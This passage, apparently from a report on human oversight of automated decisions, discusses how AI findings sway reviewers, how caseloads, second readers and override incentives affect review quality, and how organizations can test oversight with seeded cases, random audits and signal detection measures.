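Whether the reviewers trusted the judge too much depends on how common defects were in the ads they reviewed. The judge flagged 47% of the labelled scenes but 70% of the scenes in the reviewed ads. Suppose that in both sets it caught the same share of defects (26 of 29) and wrongly flagged the same share of clean scenes (30 of 91). Then about 65% of the reviewed scenes were defective, the judge's precision on them was about 84%, and the reviewers, who accepted 75% of its findings, were if anything too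 sceptical. If defects were no more common than in the labelled set, its precision was at most 35% and the reviewers were much too trusting. Nobody labelled the reviewed ads blind, so it's unclear which is closer to the truth.

Agarwaal and colleagues learned more by hiding the findings from two reviewers. On 60 of the ads, most reviewers who saw the findings marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers then checked these ads without seeing the findings and marked 33% and 19%. The second reviewer had marked 57% of the same scenes two weeks earlier with the findings on screen. Reviews without the findings found fewer problems even when they took at least as long as a typical review with them.

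The findings may have helped reviewers notice real defects that are easy to miss, or led them to mark defects that weren't there. Reviewers did use some discretion, accepting 90% of findings about garbled text, which is easy to verify, but only 61% of those about shape, colour, logos or markings. They also rejected 153 of the pronunciation judge's 187 flags.

The gap between assisted and hidden reviews averaged 31 points, with a 95% interval of 24 to 39. That interval is fairly narrow because it reflects variation between ads but not between reviewers, and only two people worked with the findings hidden. Those two agreed on product defects little more often than they would by chance. One marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in their first 20 ads and 12% in their last 20, while the other stayed at about 30%. With two people, we can't tell whose attention is typical.

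The study therefore shows that AI findings can greatly change what a reviewer marks, but not how large the effect would be in another team or how much of the acceptance was misplaced trust. To find out, the company would need more reviewers, a random order for the two conditions and blind labels for the same ads.

The company set a low threshold for the product judge to flag a scene, because a stricter setting would have caught only 15 of the 29 defective scenes. That is sensible if reviewers check each flag. Reviewers should also look at what the AI has passed. If the company had asked about the script only when the script judge found a problem, the question would have been missing from 60 of the 88 reviews in which a person found one.

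### Time and caseload

Managers often buy AI to speed up reviews, but checking its output carefully can slow them down. The typical ad review took 4.1 minutes with the AI's findings on screen and 2.9 minutes without them, so in six hours a reviewer could check about 88 ads with the findings or 124 without. If the company kept a quota of 124, reviewers using the AI would have to skip some of the checking.

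None of these studies assigned caseloads at random, so they don't establish a safe maximum. In the Madrid simulation, the assistant seemed to help less when doctors had handled more consultations in the previous two hours, but this could be chance. The ad reviewer who marked fewer defects over time also sped up, from a median of 4.4 minutes per ad to 1.5. The other reviewer also sped up but didn't mark fewer defects.

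An organization can start by timing careful reviews of an ordinary mix of cases:

cases per day = minutes available for review ÷ minutes a careful review takes

When the organization counts the minutes available for review, it should leave out breaks, training and, for moderators, time beyond any limit on exposure to disturbing material. It should time the reviews again when the software changes, because a longer explanation or more flags will take longer to check.

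### One reader or two

A second reader roughly doubles the cost of a case. How much she adds depends on whether she makes different mistakes. Suppose that each of two readers misses 40% of the AI's errors. If they work independently, they both miss:

0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

Now suppose that both see the AI's answer first, and that it misleads both of them about 30% of its errors. For each reader to miss 40% overall, she must miss one in seven of the remaining errors. The pair then misses:

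0.30 + 0.70 × (1/7)² = 31%

The second reader costs the same whether or not she sees the AI's answer, but she catches much less when she sees it. In the ad study, only one reviewer marked the problem in 26 of the 29 cases where the judge had not flagged it, compared with 30 of the 260 cases where the judge had flagged it. Agreement between people who have seen the same flag is therefore weak evidence that the flag is right.

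The second reader should see neither the AI's answer nor the first reader's. To save money, an organization can use her only when the first reader and the AI disagree. She will then miss the errors they share, which only a random sample of the cases where they agree could reveal.

### Authority to override

A reviewer may have the authority to override the software and still have good reasons not to. Staff targets like those alleged at naviHealth can discourage overrides, and so can paperwork. If approving takes ten seconds and overriding takes three minutes, ten overrides take about 28 minutes longer than ten approvals. A reviewer with a quota has to make up that time herself.

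Making the two choices equally easy removes that incentive. In the ad company's system, accepting or rejecting a finding takes one click, and a note on a rejection is optional. An insurer or bank needs reasons it can check later, so it could ask for a short one with either choice.

Radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial kept false alarms down by overriding the AI, but reviewers can also override it when it is right. Managers should judge an override by whether it was correct, and shouldn't reward or punish reviewers for how often they disagree with the AI. This recommendation is a judgment about incentives, since none of the experiments here varied the penalty for an override.

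### Feedback on outcomes

Reviewers can't learn from mistakes they never hear about. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), concluded that people develop reliable intuition only where there are regular patterns and enough feedback to learn them. Many reviewers of AI lack that feedback, and some get skewed feedback, like the fraud analysts who hear more about missed fraud than about wrongly blocked payments.

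Feedback should cover cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI as well as those where she overrode it. The organization can send her the outcome, such as a biopsy result or whether a loan was repaid, or a second reader's independent judgment if there is no outcome to send. This takes staff time, and a result that arrives six months later may not help much because she has forgotten the case. One bad outcome can also mislead her, since a reasonable decision sometimes turns out badly.

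### Redesigning an approve button

A hypothetical insurer receives 300 requests for treatment a day. Software recommends paying or refusing each one. A doctor sees a short summary, the recommendation and a button marked "Approve". She spends a minute on each request, or five hours a day. To disagree, she has to open another screen and write an explanation.

In the new design, the insurer pays the 240 requests that the software recommends paying, without a doctor's review. She gives the other 60 five minutes each, which again takes five hours. If she disagrees with the software about 15 of them, a second doctor needs another 75 minutes. The insurer will also pay for some care that the doctor might have refused under the old system. (All of these numbers are invented.)

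| Change | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Pay recommended approvals without review | Judgment that wrongful refusals do more harm than wrongful payments |
| The doctor reads the record and enters her own answer before she sees the recommendation | Mixed evidence. Deciding first reduces agreement with wrong advice, but also with right advice |
| The software stores its recommendation before it receives her answer | Evidence from Everett and colleagues' transcripts that an AI can echo the doctor |
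| The screen shows the rule and the part of the record behind the recommendation | Evidence from Chanda and colleagues that sources help, but can also mislead |
| She names the fact that makes the rule apply to this patient | Judgment |
| A warning light shows other models' confidence | One randomized trial with planted errors |
| "Pay" and "Refuse" buttons replace "Approve", and each needs a short reason | Judgment |
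| A second doctor decides disagreements without seeing either answer | Evidence from the ad study that shared flags make reviewers agree, plus the arithmetic above |
| Caseload follows from the time a careful review takes, with no target for agreement | Mostly judgment |
| Both doctors receive the results of appeals and second readings | Judgment, supported by general research on expertise |

Having the doctor decide first is the least certain choice in this design. If the software made far fewer mistakes than she did, this order could increase the total number of errors. The insurer might still choose it, because its members are entitled to a doctor's own decision and she may find something in the record that the software missed.

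If the insurer can't afford every change, it should drop the warning light first. The light is cheap to run, but the insurer would have to test it on its own software's mistakes before doctors could rely on it. The insurer should keep the doctor's five minutes with the record, because without them the doctor has no basis for disagreeing.

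## Testing whether the review works

The insurer in the last example could make every change in the table and still get as many requests wrong as before. To find out whether the changes helped, it has to compare the reviewed decisions with the right answers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts such a test with a checklist, which covers whether reviewers have had training, know about automation bias and can press a stop button. A test costs more than a checklist and needs people who know how to run experiments, but a review can pass every item on a checklist and still catch hardly any errors. The paper suggests combining the two, for example by testing where the checklist leaves doubt.

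### What to record

For each case in the test, the organization needs the reviewer's first judgment, the machine's output, the final decision and the right answer. Li and Wang's *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) recommends recording the first three when doctors use AI to assess lumps in the thyroid gland. A hospital can then count both the correct judgments that doctors abandoned and the mistakes they corrected. The right answer comes from a later outcome, such as a biopsy, or from experts who see neither the machine's output nor the reviewer's decision.

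Suppose that a platform's software decides whether to remove or keep 10,000 reported posts, and gets 500 of them wrong. Reviewers check them all. They correct 40% of the software's errors, or 200, but they also wrongly overturn 2% of its 9,500 right decisions, or 190. The number of errors falls only from 500 to 490:

500 − 200 + 190 = 490

The table adds invented figures for the reviewers' first judgments.

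| First judgment | Software | Posts | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8,700 | 8,700 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 800 | 610 | 190 |
| Right | Wrong | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Reviewers failed to correct 300 of the software's errors. In 100 of those cases, they were right at first but changed their answer to match the software's, while in the other 200 they had made the same mistake themselves. The platform couldn't tell these two groups apart without the first judgments, and each group needs a different remedy. Showing the software's answer later might help reviewers correct some of the 100 errors, but it wouldn't help with the other 200.

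Asking for a first judgment can change how people review. If reviewers normally see the software's answer straight away, the platform should ask for first judgments on a random part of the queue and check whether the final decisions differ from those on the rest. A reviewer may also take less care over a first judgment when she knows she will see the software's answer afterwards. To learn how well she does alone, the platform can hide that answer for a small random share of posts, even after her first judgment.

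The improvement of 10 could easily be due to chance. Reviewers changed 390 decisions, which gives the net result a margin of error of about 39 (1.96 × √390), so the true effect could be anywhere from 29 more errors to 49 fewer. At 400 decisions a day, the review took 25 working days. The review could still be worthwhile if the 200 corrected errors were mostly missed threats and the 190 new ones were mostly wrongly deleted jokes, which is a reason to record how serious each error is.

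A platform that can't run the full test can start by checking the overrides. When there are only two possible decisions, review changes the number of errors only where a reviewer overturns the software. Experts who judge those 390 posts blind can therefore find the net effect without looking at the other 9,610. They can't find the catch rate this way, because the errors reviewers missed are all among the 9,610.

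### The person, the machine and the two together

In the example, reviewers alone would make 1,000 errors, the software alone 500, and the two together 490. The vendor could truthfully advertise that its software cuts reviewers' errors by half. That is a good reason to use the software, but it doesn't show that the review helps. To test the review, the platform has to compare the two together with the software alone.

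*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g) to combine studies that used different scales. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone in that experiment, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

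The average combines two opposite results. When people alone beat the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was stronger, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This fits the results, though the experiments didn't test it directly.

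Most of that evidence concerns AI from before the current generation of LLMs. A preprint by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern is much the same. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52) than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Pairs did better in studies that gave the person and the AI different parts of the task. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong.

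Both analyses may slightly exaggerate the shortfall. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will still score higher by luck, and the pair then has to beat that inflated score. This matters little when one is far better than the other. An organization can avoid the problem by using one set of cases to decide which is stronger and another to test the pair.

The averages may also understate how well experienced reviewers work with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave participants about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, human–AI pairs scored 0.31 below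 the better of the two working alone. With both explanations and feedback, pairs scored 0.30 above it, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random. A platform should therefore repeat its test after reviewers have used the software for some months, since first-week results may not last.

### Sensitivity and bias

Reviewers can let an error through because they don't recognize it, or because they suspect it but let it pass. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes separating these two causes with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise.

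In this theory, each post gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that the software is wrong. The software's wrong decisions give more evidence on average than its right ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer overrides the software when the evidence exceeds a level called her criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the distance of her criterion from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means she is reluctant to override.

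d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful override rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(wrongful override rate)]

Here z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. A catch rate of 40% gives −0.25 and a wrongful override rate of 2% gives −2.05, so:

d′ = −0.25 + 2.05 = 1.80

c = −½ × (−0.25 − 2.05) = 1.15

The next table shows what the same theory predicts would happen if either number changed. The predictions assume two bell curves of equal width, which is a simplification.

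| Reviewers | d′ | c | Errors caught | Right decisions overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 1.80 | 1.15 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| Readier to override | 1.80 | 0.65 | 299 | 575 | 776 |
| More reluctant to override | 1.80 | 1.64 | 115 | 53 | 438 |
| Better at recognizing errors | 2.50 | 1.15 | 269 | 77 | 308 |

A manager who sees a catch rate of 40% may tell reviewers to be more suspicious. If that lowers their criterion without raising their sensitivity, they will catch about 100 more errors but overturn nearly 400 more correct decisions. At this sensitivity, reviewers would leave the fewest total errors by overriding less often, because the software's correct decisions outnumber its wrong ones by 19 to 1, but they would then catch only 23% of its errors. The measured criterion of 1.15 is about right if leaving an error in place does 2.4 times as much harm as overturning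 a correct decision.

Higher sensitivity (d′) reduces both kinds of mistake at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists things that stop overseers from noticing a problem, including badly designed screens, too little time, lapses of attention and gaps in training. Removing any of these, or giving reviewers facts that the software lacks, could raise d′.

The criterion depends more on incentives. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a paper on visual perception, explains that people adjust it to the payoffs for a correct detection and a false alarm. The paperwork and staff targets that discourage overrides would therefore raise the criterion, c, without making anyone better at spotting errors. If a change to the review raises or lowers both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate, it has probably shifted the criterion more than the sensitivity.

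### Seeded cases

An organization can measure the catch rate directly by slipping seeded cases, which have known right answers, into the reviewers' ordinary queue. EDPS describes a similar system already used with X-ray screeners, Threat Image Projection, which shows them fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells them whether they found each one. This both tests the screeners and helps keep them alert.

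The number of seeded errors needed to estimate a catch rate of about 40% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 369

The 369 cases are enough to estimate the team's catch rate, but not each reviewer's. If 20 reviewers share the cases, each gets about 18, and someone who catches 7 could have a true catch rate anywhere from roughly 20% to 60%. That range is too wide for managers to rank reviewers by their results.

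The best seeded cases are mistakes the software actually made. Errors found through appeals are convenient but probably too easy to spot, since somebody has already noticed them. Errors found in a random audit are more representative of the software's ordinary mistakes. Some seeded cases should be correct decisions, so that a reviewer can't score well by overriding everything that looks odd.

The test should also include errors in both directions, such as scores that are too low and scores that are too high. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a piece of schoolwork already marked 5 out of 10. The work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in another. Teachers were randomly told that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI. When the mark was too low, teachers told it came from an AI gave final marks that were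 on average 1.59 points from the fair one, against 1.39 for the others. The adjusted difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too high, the label made no clear difference.

The teachers had a list of the right answers, so the experiment measured their willingness to overrule a mark more than their ability to find a mistake. An insurer whose software is too strict could have the same problem. If the insurer tested its doctors only with planted wrongful approvals, it would never find out that they let wrongful denials stand.

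Reviewers may recognize seeded cases. A post might mention last year's election, link to an account that has since closed, or turn up twice. Reviewers who suspect a test will look harder, so the measured catch rate will be too high. The platform can reduce the risk by updating details, using each case only once per reviewer and spreading the cases out. For a team that makes 12,800 decisions a day, 369 cases over 20 working days come to about one in every 700 decisions. The platform can also ask reviewers afterwards which cases they suspected.

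A seeded case must not have real consequences. A platform has to intercept the decision before it affects a user, and a hospital has to make sure an invented patient doesn't delay care for a real one. Platforms should also seed graphic material sparingly, so that moderators don't have to watch additional violent videos just for a test.

### Random audits

Seeded cases show how reviewers handle errors that the organization already knows about. To find the others, it has to audit random samples.

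In the example, reviewers left 9,610 of the software's decisions in place, and 300 of those (3.1%) were wrong. If experts judged a random 1,000 of them blind, they would find about 31 errors. Allowing for chance, the platform could then estimate that reviewers had missed between about 200 and 400 errors, for a catch rate between a third and a half. If the seeded cases had suggested a catch rate of 70%, the platform would know that those cases were too easy or that reviewers had recognized them.

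This audit covers only reported posts, so the platform needs separate samples of unflagged posts and of removals that nobody appealed.

Li and Wang describe a problem with thyroid studies in which researchers check only selected cases. Examining tissue removed in surgery gives a fairly certain diagnosis, but surgeons operate mainly on patients whose scans, biopsies or symptoms look suspicious. A study that includes only those patients leaves out most patients, and the accuracy it reports may not hold for the rest. The remedy is to follow unoperated patients long enough to see whether cancer appears.

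### Languages and patient groups

Like Meta's average error rate, the total in the example could hide worse results outside English. The 10,000 posts might divide like this:

| | Posts | Software's errors | Caught | Right decisions overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8,000 | 300 | 160 | 100 | 240 |
| Other languages | 2,000 | 200 | 40 | 90 | 250 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |

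Review reduces errors by a fifth in English but increases them by a quarter in other languages. Each language therefore needs its own sample, and a small language needs nearly as many seeded cases as a large one. A platform that can't afford to test every language should start with those that have the fewest reviewers or the most complaints.

Hospitals should also compare results by who operates the equipment. Li and Wang cite an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with an AI ultrasound tool. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe. The operators' biopsy recommendations did not improve after they saw its output (69.8% were correct before and 69.2% after). Five patients are too few to show how well the tool works in general, but a test on images that experts had already selected would not have shown this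 variation.

### A low override rate

Many organizations already record how often reviewers override the software, but that rate alone doesn't show whether the review works. EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. If the system is right 95% of the time, officers who made no mistakes would produce that figure, but so would officers who overrode 5% of its recommendations at random.

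In the platform example, reviewers override 3.9% of decisions, close to the ideal 5%, yet almost half of their overrides are wrong. A change in the override rate is more useful than its level. If the rate drops from 4% to 1% in a month when the software hasn't changed, a manager should find out whether reviewers have become tired, rushed or worried about being blamed.

### When nobody agrees on the right answer

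Experts will disagree about some posts, treatments and loans. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers written criteria for such cases because, for example, whether a remark is toxic can depend on the community it affects. The experts who judge the sample should use the same criteria, and the organization should set them before anyone sees the results. Criteria for fairness are especially hard to choose because fairness has several definitions, and a decision system can't satisfy all of them at once.

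Several experts can then judge each case independently. Where nearly all of them agree, the organization can treat their answer as the right one. It should report disputed cases separately rather than settle them by majority vote. If the experts clearly support 150 of the 390 overrides, clearly reject 140 and split over the remaining 100, the review could on balance have prevented up to 110 errors or added up to 90, depending on how the disputed cases are counted. The platform would then learn more from clarifying its rule than from a larger sample.

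Even without a right answer, a platform can test whether its reviewers are consistent. It can show the same post to different reviewers, or to the same reviewer some weeks later, and it can change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the author's apparent nationality. If the decision changes, at least one of the decisions was wrong or arbitrary. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, though, because reviewers can all be wrong in the same way.

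### Acting on the results

An organization should decide in advance which results would make it change or stop the review. In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues warn that, in hindsight, people can justify almost any form of oversight as the best available. The table gives a starting point, based more on judgment than on experiments.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers often give up a right first judgment | Redesign when and how they see the machine's answer |
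| Reviewers catch clearly more errors when they get extra time on a random part of the queue | Hire more staff or send fewer cases to review |
| Reviewers and the machine make the same mistakes, even with extra time | Provide better information, specialist reviewers or different software |
| The pair does at least as much harm through errors as the machine alone | Redesign and test again. If that fails, stop reviewing every case, but keep appeals and audits |
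| The pair does more harm through errors than reviewers alone | Withdraw the machine for those cases |

The fourth response doesn't apply where the law requires a person to decide, or where the decision depends on a patient's own wishes. In those cases the organization has to keep improving the review or stop using the machine.

The platform in the example would probably keep its English review and try to raise reviewers' sensitivity. For the other languages, it should first check whether the reviewers can read the posts. If they can't, it should stop them from overturning decisions in those languages until it has hired people who can, because the software alone makes 200 errors there and review raises that to 250. Even without review, the software gets 10% of those posts wrong, twice its overall error rate, so the platform might also restrict what the software may remove by itself in those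 languages.

Test results go out of date when the software, the staff or the mix of cases changes. Regularly including a few seeded cases can reveal that something has changed, and a fuller test after each major update can identify what it was.
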